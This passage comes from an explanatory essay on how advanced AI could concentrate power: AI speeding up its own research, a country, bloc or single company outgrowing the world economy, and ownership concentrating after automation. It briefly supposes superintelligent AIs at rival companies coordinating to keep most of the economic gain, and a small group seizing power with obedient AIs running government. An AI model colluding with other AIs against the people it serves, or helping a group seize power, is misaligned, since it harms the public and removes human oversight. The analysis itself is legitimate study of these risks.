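METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, but it had less evidence for how much AI had contributed. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI accounts for about 40% of current progress (0.8 out of 2). By this rough calculation, Anthropic had not reached what Bostrom calls the "crossover", the point at which an AI's own work drives most of its improvement. The calculation leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the true share could be higher.

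Employees gave far larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered quick polls with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The index also has weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving more than on others, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

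AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Epoch AI links the change to new training methods and to using more computing power for each answer.

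*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, summarises another experiment, which tested whether AI could make a research discovery by itself. The models had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that technique, but the models had never seen it. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

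Epoch AI's result is consistent with METR's, because METR measured how fast people and AI improved models together, while Epoch AI tested what AI could invent alone, on only one problem. An AI could save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments while people still came up with the best ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found the same division of labour in two case studies, in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results.

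OpenAI's agents are quickly getting better at research tasks, according to internal figures in the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

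Yudkowsky had allowed for a stage like this. In one of his scenarios, an AI can't do much to speed up its own progress until it is about as good at computer science as human scientists, so they must keep improving it until then. His median guess was that runaway self-improvement would need an AI far more capable than a program that optimises other programs, but well short of a very fast artificial version of the mathematician John von Neumann. Present systems are somewhere in that range, so the evidence from 2026 is consistent with his view. It doesn't confirm it, because a doubling of pace is far smaller than the jump he expected.

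The AI Futures Project expects the missing abilities soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main evidence for these forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rely too much on tidy tests. He found that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the group's earlier "AI 2027" scenario had predicted.

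Even a strong loop would produce a local takeoff only if one company gained much more from it than the others did. There is a hint of such a gap in METR's estimates, which put the speed-up at 1.9 times for Anthropic alone and 1.4 times when models from every developer were included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The comparison may also be uneven, because METR had access to Anthropic's unreleased models but did not assess other companies' internal data. OpenAI's agents are also taking on longer research tasks, so Anthropic is not the only company with the beginnings of such a loop.

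## The view that a leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing faster than everyone else. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson describes how a leader in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking an international rule. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. He thinks the United States or China could probably reach that share once it had artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work. But he isn't sure either country would make the effort needed to keep its technology from spreading.

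### A lead measured in years

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, and one has an economy 50% larger than the other. At 3% a year, an economy takes about 14 years to grow by 50%, so the smaller country reaches each level of output about 14 years after the larger one. If growth speeds up along the path, that delay stays the same, but the ratio between the two economies rises. Once both economies are doubling every two years, the larger one is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the size of the smaller.

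| Time for output to double | Doublings in 14 years | Leader's size relative to the follower | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% a year) | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 73% |
| 5 years | 2.8 | 7 times | 87% |
| 2 years | 7 | 128 times | 99% |

A smaller head start could also become a large gap if growth sped up. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output and China at about 20%, so the American economy is about a quarter larger, a lead of seven and a half years at 3% growth. If the United States kept that lead in years while both economies doubled every two years, its economy would be nearly 14 times as large as China's.

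This arithmetic treats a country's total output as a measure of its technological progress, but India's economy is larger than Switzerland's and India is not decades ahead in technology. Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* makes the same link when it suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output. The link makes more sense after AGI, when a larger economy could run more AI researchers regardless of its population's size or education.

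The gap also can't widen forever. Ord expects superexponential growth in AI to be temporary. As AI takes over more of AI research, each round of improvement takes less time, but the time can't fall to zero, so growth settles at a fast exponential rate and eventually stops at a ceiling. If economic output followed the same course, the leader's advantage would stop widening when growth became exponential and disappear once the follower reached the ceiling too.

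### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy than like separate ones. If the United States, with 25% of world output, stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with each other, the other 75% would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

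A country with a quarter of world output can't easily bargain its way to a majority, because without trade its share would shrink towards 0%. A natural deal would divide the gains so that every country kept its present share, and Davidson notes that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority. A bloc with 60% is in a much stronger position. It could outgrow the rest without trading with them, so it can refuse any deal that would end its lead.

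Davidson thinks a leading country could produce more than half of world output. The American share could rise to about 70% if AI raised it by the same factor as industrialisation raised Britain's, and China could also pass half if it led in AI. By his count, the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The threshold comes from an example in which every country gets AGI at once. A country that got it much earlier might be able to outgrow the rest from a smaller starting share. In an exchange with Davidson, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a six-month lead could be enough even for a small country.

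Leaving the world economy would also lower a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A bloc with 60% of world output would keep that share, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. Recovering from a threefold fall takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week.

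Assuming equal losses favours the bloc. In the ten-village example, a village that stopped trading lost nine goods while each of the others lost one. A bloc with more than half the world economy would fare better than a single village. But if its output fell to a third of its previous level while everyone else's only halved, its share would drop from 60% to 50% and it would lose its majority. The bloc might also recover slowly if it could no longer import machines it needed to grow, such as ASML's.

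Davidson finds a gradual separation more plausible than a sudden one. The bloc would replace its foreign suppliers over time, so its output would keep rising, though more slowly than it could have. It might not have to separate at all if the threat of leaving persuaded others to accept a trade deal that kept it ahead.

### Stopping technology from spreading

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the 20th century by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that answers improved as the model used more computing power, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier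 to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they pay for, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip they buy.

A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Suppose an American firm sells an advanced robot to a German one. Both firms gain, but German engineers also learn how to build such robots, and other German companies learn from them. Nobody pays the American firm for that knowledge, and the firm has little reason to care that the sale reduces America's share of future output. The government could ban the sale or demand a price that also covers the knowledge. A ban would make the United States poorer in the short run and might send the customer to a Chinese supplier.

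Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread if nobody makes this effort, partly because the most profitable use of American AI would often be to run existing factories abroad.

Current American policy could both help and hinder the country in outgrowing the rest of the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the first industrial countries pulled away from the rest, and describes a plan for "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Selling AI abroad could make American firms dominant, but it also gives other countries products to learn from. The United States also restricts exports of AI chips, and Davidson thinks a bloc is most likely to outgrow the world if America and its allies extend those controls against authoritarian countries. He doubts that Americans would willingly shut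 out other democracies and make themselves poorer. A small group that had seized power might do so, especially if obedient AIs ran the government and much of the economy for it.

Past attempts to keep industrial technology secret suggest that a leading country would struggle to protect its lead. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes how England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Unlike England, a leader in AI might be able to train its AIs to refuse to help foreigners copy its technology.

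Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, models this contest between a leader and a follower. He tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (the technology gap), in how widely its economy uses AI (the deployment gap) and in hardware, and in some versions of the model also in capital. Leaving out the initial head start and any shortage of hardware, two equations describe the technology and deployment gaps:

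- Yearly change in the technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap
- Yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

a and b are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, for example through copying. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, by generating experience and data, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. If β × ρ is larger than a × b, any lead keeps growing. So a leader can extend its lead even if its technology leaks and its AI never improves itself.

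In Sytsma's ranges, the fastest rates of closing are 30% and 36% a year, which multiply to about 0.11, so the lead still grows if β and ρ are both above 0.33. Sytsma lets each vary from 0 to 1 because no historical evidence shows how large they are. If we pick both at random from that range, the lead grows about 65% of the time even with the fastest copying he allows. The model makes clear what would have to be true for a lead to last, but how often its simulations end in dominance depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

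Sytsma also finds that if investment responds slowly to profits, the gap between the leader and the rest takes longer to open but still opens. He finds that a shortage of chips and data centres can even help the leader, because it has more income to spend on building them. A follower, in his results, gains much more by acting early than by waiting until the gap is wide.

### Why the winners might split

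If a group outgrows the rest of the world, its members learn how some of them could outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 outgrow the remaining 25. After seven rounds, the leading bloc would have only two people. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, since its members would have a good chance of being outgrown later.

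Davidson suggests several reasons why a bloc might form anyway. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He puts more weight on two other answers. A bloc of democracies could share an ideology that no smaller group within it could match. If the winner were a single country, its government could stop half the economy from breaking away. This last answer works only while the government stays independent of the people who own the AI.

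### Claiming resources in space

The other route to dominance that Davidson describes is to claim resources that nobody owns yet. The largest is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest could raise its output up to a billionfold if it had enough raw materials.

If every country claimed space in proportion to the size of its economy, nobody's share would change. A country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the sunlight. But Davidson points out that such a division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has reached 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of technology, the others can catch up and its share would fall. But if it has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, its rivals would have only a tenth of the resources between them even after matching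 its technology.

Space could create dominance as well as preserve it if the first country there could take far more than its share. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack, who used to work there, discuss why the United States could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's large rocket, Starship, is flying. That is about four times its share of world output. Whoever industrialises space first might also take the scarce orbital slots, learn from more attempts and build with materials that don't have to be launched from Earth. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or attacking launch sites. And 99% of launch capacity is still very far from control of the sun's energy, since other countries could build their own large rockets before anyone had captured much of it.

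Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to turning wealth into control. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia. When a critic raised this, Davidson accepted that his essay had overlooked it. He replied that a country holding nearly everything in space would determine most of the future even if Russia kept its own territory. He added that the country's huge technological lead might eventually let it disable Russia's weapons.

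### One company against the rest of the world

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he still calls it "strikingly plausible" that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then protect its lead by buying most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable laws or sabotaging its rivals. By then AI would be doing far more mental work than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

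To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital. Davidson estimates the world's stock at $400 trillion, four times annual world output, so even a company spending $1 trillion a year could not buy enough. It would have to build robots and factories that could make more robots and factories. If it started with $1 trillion of such capital and doubled it every month, it would have $256 trillion after eight months and $512 trillion after nine, which would be more than half of the total if everyone else's capital stayed at about $400 trillion.

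Davidson bet against doubling this fast soon after AGI. In *The industrial explosion* he had estimated about a year per doubling, and AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. A rival would probably have equally good AI long before then.

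He later added a note to the essay saying that he had started counting the company's lead too early, because rivals would not have equally good AI until the leader's software had stopped improving rapidly. By then the company would have far better AI than the first AGI and more time to experiment with robots, so monthly doubling seemed more plausible. But when he discussed the case again, he thought a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital were more realistic than nine months and $1 trillion. The company's capital would then have to double about every 17 days, and he still expected the company to fail.

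A company has an advantage over a country because it can more easily refuse deals that would give away its technology. But it would need its government's permission, and the government would have strong reasons to step in as the company gained industrial power that it could use to make weapons.

### Whether growth would speed up enough

The case for superexponential growth is that output can pay for more AI workers and more research, which raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even though new ideas keep getting harder to find, as long as doubling all workers and machines multiplies output by at least about 1.6. Economists usually assume that output would double. In their review of the economic research, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

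The main current objection is that production has "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that every task is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks can't make up for scarcity in others. Suppose a product needs design and assembly, and output is 1 / (1/design + 1/assembly). If people supply 10 units of each, output is 5. If AI then makes design unlimited, output rises only to 10, because assembly still limits it.

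Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. To measure which tasks firms had automated, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". If automation continues as in the past, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only when the last weak links, the tasks that hold back output, disappear. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

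The example of design and assembly also shows why others expect larger gains. Once AI does all the design, the designers can move to assembly, which raises output from 10 to 20, four times the original level. If the same formula is applied to many tasks, unlimited automation of 90% of them would multiply output by 100. That would mean growth of 58% a year if the increase took ten years, but only 6% a year if it took 80. Weak links therefore limit the speed of the gain much more than its total size.

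Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, growth explodes if two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas: progress in each field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, fully automating software research and just 5% of work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

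Erdil and Besiroglu also assess older objections to explosive growth, meaning growth of more than 30% a year:

| Objection | Reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Countries have strong economic and military reasons not to, and AI gets cheaper to train | Unlikely |
| Land and energy will run short | Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and cities and buildings cover under 2% of habitable land | Unlikely |
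| Some tasks will take decades longer to automate | A delay of more than 40 years looks implausible, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| People won't be able to trust AI to work unsupervised | People would have to keep doing a large share of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | Adding AI workers raises output even without new technology | Very unlikely |

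Even if each obstacle to explosive growth is unlikely to matter, the chance that at least one does can be substantial. Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds that AI would automate most work and cause explosive growth by the end of this century.

Davidson's argument requires output to double every few years, though not to become infinite. At the 2.5% growth that Jones and Tonetti project for 2075 in their slower case, a 14-year lead would make an economy only about 40% larger than its follower.

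## The view that ownership concentrates while production stays spread out

A country can keep its factories and its jobs and still lose most of the income they produce, if foreigners own the factories or the technology that runs them. The fourth view is that advanced AI will cause this on a large scale. No single writer is the main defender of this view, and its parts come from Davidson and from economists who study large firms, the market for AI models and the ownership of capital.

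### American AI in a German factory

Davidson imagines that American companies have developed AI that can do any mental work. To make robots, the AI needs machine tools, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. So it tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

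Who gets the income depends on bargaining. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but if several compete, the German firm might keep most of it. Suppose a robot sells for €100 and the factory spends €40 on materials. The other €60 is split among the workers, the factory's owner and the AI company. The table uses invented amounts to show how much the arrangement matters.

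| Arrangement | Workers | German owner | American company | Value added in Germany | Profit Germany can tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-owned factory, one AI seller | €10 | €5 | €45 | €15 | €5 |
| German-owned factory, competing AI sellers | €10 | €45 | €5 | €55 | €45 |
| American-owned factory, income taken as profit | €10 | €0 | €50 | €60 | €50 |
| American-owned factory, income taken mostly as a fee for the AI | €10 | €0 | €50 | €15 | €5 |

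Davidson pointed out that what a factory produces on German soil counts towards German output, so the German government can tax it. That is true if an American company owns the factory and takes its income as profit. But if the company bills its German subsidiary €45 for the use of its AI, that money counts as payment for an import from the United States, and the profit Germany can tax falls from €50 to €5. The factory still makes the same robots with the same workers. Tax authorities try to limit such fees to what an independent buyer would pay, but this is hard to work out when nobody else sells anything comparable.

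Daniel Kokotajlo compared the arrangement to the factories, mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies. He noted that much of that trade was peaceful, yet the Europeans still ended up dominant. Another objection was that superintelligent AIs working for rival companies could coordinate and keep most of the gain. Davidson found the colonial comparison chilling, but he thought some suppliers would have bargaining power. ASML, for example, could turn down a bad offer and wait a few months for the second-best AI company to catch up. Kokotajlo replied that the leading AI company could buy ASML or outbid it for the parts ASML needs. Davidson also left open whether American companies could use their profits to buy most of the world's factories, and so own the production itself rather than only charge for the technology.

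### A century of growing firms

Large firms' share of production was growing long before AI. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) measures this growth in the United States from 1918 to 2018. It uses digitised versions of the American tax authority's annual tables, which group corporations into size bands and give the number of firms in each band and their total assets, sales or income. The paper estimates the largest firms' share from these figures, fitting a curve where the cut-off for the largest firms falls within a band.

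The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Sales are less concentrated, but the top 1%'s share of them also rose, from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. The next table gives the top 1%'s average share of assets in three decades.

| Sector | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
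| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Manufacturing and mining became concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services and shops mostly afterwards. Foreign trade is unlikely to be the main cause, because American trade did not grow relative to the economy in the first half of the twentieth century, when manufacturers were growing fastest. Fixed costs, which a firm pays however little it sells, fit the evidence better. The Becker Friedman Institute's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that industries with higher fixed costs tend to be more concentrated, and that industries in which concentration rose faster tended to grow faster. In their own summary, Kwon and colleagues add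 that technology may have made large organisations easier to run, though they say that causes are hard to establish.

The top 1% of US corporations grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. This growth doesn't explain the rise in concentration, because Kwon and colleagues found a similar rise when they followed a fixed number of firms, such as the largest 5,000. In manufacturing, the hundred largest firms raised their share of assets from about 20% in 1909 to more than 50% by the 1970s. But studies of only the twenty or so largest companies in the whole economy tend to find weaker trends. Several thousand large firms have therefore grown faster than medium-sized ones, which gives little reason to expect a single firm to outgrow all the others.

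Large firms have not become steadily more profitable either. Profits as a share of sales collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, declined until the 1980s and then rose slightly. If growing larger had given firms ever more power to overcharge customers, we would expect profits to have risen along with concentration. Kwon and colleagues warn against treating concentration as a measure of market power, since fierce competition can also concentrate an industry by driving out weaker firms.

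Jobs have become less concentrated in the largest firms than sales have. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann collected similar records for ten other market economies in *Business Concentration around the World* (2026). In the countries with sales data, the top 1% of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. The top 1% of firms by number of employees had about half of all jobs throughout the 20th century. In Switzerland, the top 1%'s share of sales rose from about 50% in the 1960s to nearly 87% by 2020, while its share of jobs rose only from about 40% in the 1930s to 47%, according to NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026).

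Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms grew by buying machines instead of hiring, since automation has high upfront costs that big firms are more willing to pay. Their growth is the closest historical parallel to the fourth view, because their share of output grew without a matching growth in their share of workers. In retail, where there has been less scope to automate, the largest firms' share of jobs rose almost as much as their share of sales. The top 1% of firms by sales and the top 1% by employees are not identical groups, though.

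### More chains, but perhaps more choice

A firm can come to dominate a country's market by opening branches everywhere, which may leave each town with more competitors than before. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If a town has one pottery and a second opens and takes half the market, the town's score falls from 1 to 0.5 (0.5² + 0.5²).

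Suppose the ten villages have not yet specialised, and each has one independent pottery. The index is 1 in every village and 0.1 for the ten together. Then a chain opens a second pottery in each village and takes half the customers. The index falls to 0.5 in every village but rises to 0.275 for the ten together, because one firm now sells half of all the pots. If the independent potteries then close, the index returns to 1 in every village and rises to 1 for the ten together, because one firm owns the whole industry.

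Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, argued that American industries had mostly gone through the first of these changes. Using a commercial database of businesses and their branches from 1990 to 2014, they found that concentration rose nationally but fell in the average postcode area. Industries with falling local concentration employed 78% of workers. Large firms helped cause both trends by expanding into new places. The leading firm in an industry had a branch in 5.4% of local markets in 1990 and 15.5% in 2014. When the supermarket chain Walmart opened a store, the local concentration index fell by about 0.15 and stayed lower for at least seven years. Every four Walmart openings led to a net gain of about three local businesses, so some competitors closed but most survived.

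The database may not be good enough to support this. Decker (2020), commenting on the study under the same title, *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, noted that for firms with several branches, 95% of the branch sales figures were estimates. The estimates seemed to be based largely on the number of employees, so he thought the study had probably measured the concentration of jobs instead of sales. Closures could also take years to appear in the data, so a shop that Walmart had put out of business would still look like a competitor.

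Official census data, which firms must supply by law, show the opposite trend for sales. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023), in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, found that the average concentration index for sales within a county rose from 0.41 in 1992 to 0.45 in 2017. The index for jobs fell from 0.33 to 0.31, a drop of 7%, though the abstract of another version of the paper gives 5%. Jobs had moved from manufacturing, where a few employers often dominate a county, to services such as hair salons, where this is rare. If each industry had kept its 1992 share of jobs, local concentration of jobs would have risen by 9%.

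Smith and Ocampo (2025), in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration*, used census data on what every American retailer sold and found that local and national concentration rose together. They agree with Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues that firms grew nationally mostly by entering new places. So there is fairly strong evidence that ownership can concentrate while shops and plants stay spread out, but much weaker evidence that this gives customers in each place more choice.

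### Why a few firms might sell most of the AI

Large AI models have costs that favour big firms. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines a market in which developers have to pay for computing power, data and scarce specialists before they can sell anything. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion and running it costs $20 a year for each customer. To cover its costs in the first year, a developer with 10 million customers would have to charge each of them $1,020, while one with a billion customers would have to charge only $30. The published version of the paper discusses the risk of a natural monopoly, meaning an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. The same model can also serve lawyers, programmers and factories, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

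Korinek and Vipra focus on two dangers. The first is that the market could tip, meaning that one supplier's lead grows until nearly everyone uses that supplier. More customers would bring in more revenue and data, which the supplier could use to build a better model and attract still more customers. The second is vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. A cloud company that also develops models could offer its own model cheaper computing power than it offers rivals. They warn that as AI becomes more capable, a concentrated market could give a few firms unprecedented power.

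The advantage of size shrinks if a model costs more to run. Reasoning models use more computing power for each answer, and AI that managed a whole factory would use far more. If running the model in the example cost $500 per customer instead of $20, the smaller developer would need $1,500 from each customer and the larger one $510, a ratio of about three to one instead of 34 to one. A larger share of what customers paid would then go to the owners of the chips.

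Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that concentration will last because companies improve AI by using ever more computing power and data. He adds that high revenue per employee at AI companies may reflect their power to set prices rather than how much they produce. If so, a country's share of world output could rise simply because its AI firms charged more. His argument that concentration will last depends on scale remaining the main route to better AI, but more efficient training methods also matter and can spread quickly. Muon, for example, went from a public contest to a large Chinese model.

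### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers and misses some owners. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google has the most, with about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and its own chips provide around three-quarters of that. Chips that Google designed and kept therefore make up nearly a fifth of all the AI computing power sold in that period.

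Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use to train and run their models. Google does own chips, but divides them between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly relied on other companies' computing power, though Epoch AI notes that both reportedly want to invest in their own.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate estimates, published in September 2026, of how much computing power five leading developers use. Much of the world's supply goes to other users. But Epoch AI expects that the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. After that, their computing power could grow quickly only if the world built chips and data centres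 faster, and companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

A fee from the German factory would therefore pass through several firms. The AI developer would pay a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company would have bought its chips from a designer, usually Nvidia. Nvidia has a near-monopoly on supplying them, according to *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of the research. Google's chips are the main exception, and Anthropic's plan to buy a large number of them in 2026 gives Google a customer Nvidia might otherwise have had. Any of these firms could take a large part of the gain if it were the only one without competitors.

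### What competition does to the price

So far, no AI developer has a monopoly. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, another page of the same online summary, points out that some of Korinek and Vipra's own evidence counts against one forming. A newcomer reached the top ranks in 17 months, and developers competed much as in a textbook price war, where sellers of similar products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer.

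Competition between the leading AI developers was still close in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that, as a coding agent, the model did about as well as Anthropic's best public models at about half the cost per task.

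A price war is good for the German factory but may not last. In the earlier example, two equally good developers would push the price down towards $20 a year, the cost of running the model, and neither would recover the $10 billion it had spent on training. Investors might cover these losses for years in the hope that their developer would win the market. If they stopped, some developers would have to merge, close or sell something their rivals couldn't match. Low prices today are weak evidence about how many firms will be left once AI can run a factory.

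Open-weight models limit prices even if investors lose patience, because anyone with enough chips can keep running a model once it has been released. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading closed models. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees (described in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

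Suppose the best American AI would add €50 to what the German factory earns on each robot, and an open-weight model would add €40 after the cost of running it. The factory's owner would then pay at most €10 per robot for the American AI, even if only one company sold it. The maximum stays this low only while the open-weight model is nearly as good and legal to use. The committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If the leading AI improved so quickly that being a few months behind made an enormous difference, the open-weight model might add only €5, and the American company could charge up to €45.

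### Who owns the capital after full automation

Even if a few firms took most of the income, it wouldn't follow that a few people did, because pension funds and small savers also own shares in large companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that personal wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. They think this was probably wrong about the past but would become right once machines could do all the work.

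Their reason is that production currently needs both machines and workers. When owners add machines but there are no more workers to run them, each extra machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Wages rise, so people who own nothing share in the growth. Once machines can do every job, including making more machines, adding capital no longer requires more workers, so its returns needn't fall. Nearly all income then goes to owners, and those who save the most own a growing share of wealth.

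Differences in saving would compound. Take two families with equal wealth, both earning 10% a year on it. One reinvests everything and the other spends half its income, so their fortunes grow by 10% and 5% a year. After 50 years the first family is about ten times as rich as the second. A family that started with nothing, and could no longer earn a wage, would still have nothing. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich gave away far more than they ever have. They think the tax would have to be global, since owners can move capital out of a country that taxes it heavily. Taxing the German factory raises a similar problem, because its American owner can turn taxable profit into a fee without moving any machines.

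The argument holds only if automation is complete, or very nearly so. If some essential tasks still required people, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links, those tasks would become the scarce part of production and the people doing them could earn high wages. People might also keep paying for human teachers, nurses or musicians even when a machine could do the work. The saving gap may not last for generations either, because heirs divide fortunes and spend them, though Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could help the rich control how their descendants use the money.

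Other critics object that the argument assumes AIs will do what their owners want and that courts and markets will go on protecting property. A defender replied that one sentence stating those assumptions would be enough. But one critic argued that people could lose control of capital even if every AI did as its creator asked. He imagined a wealthy philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AIs in charge because they would guard its mission more reliably than people. The foundation keeps its discoveries and reinvests all its income, and the founder can't take the money back if he changes his mind.

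## Whether places have become less self-sufficient

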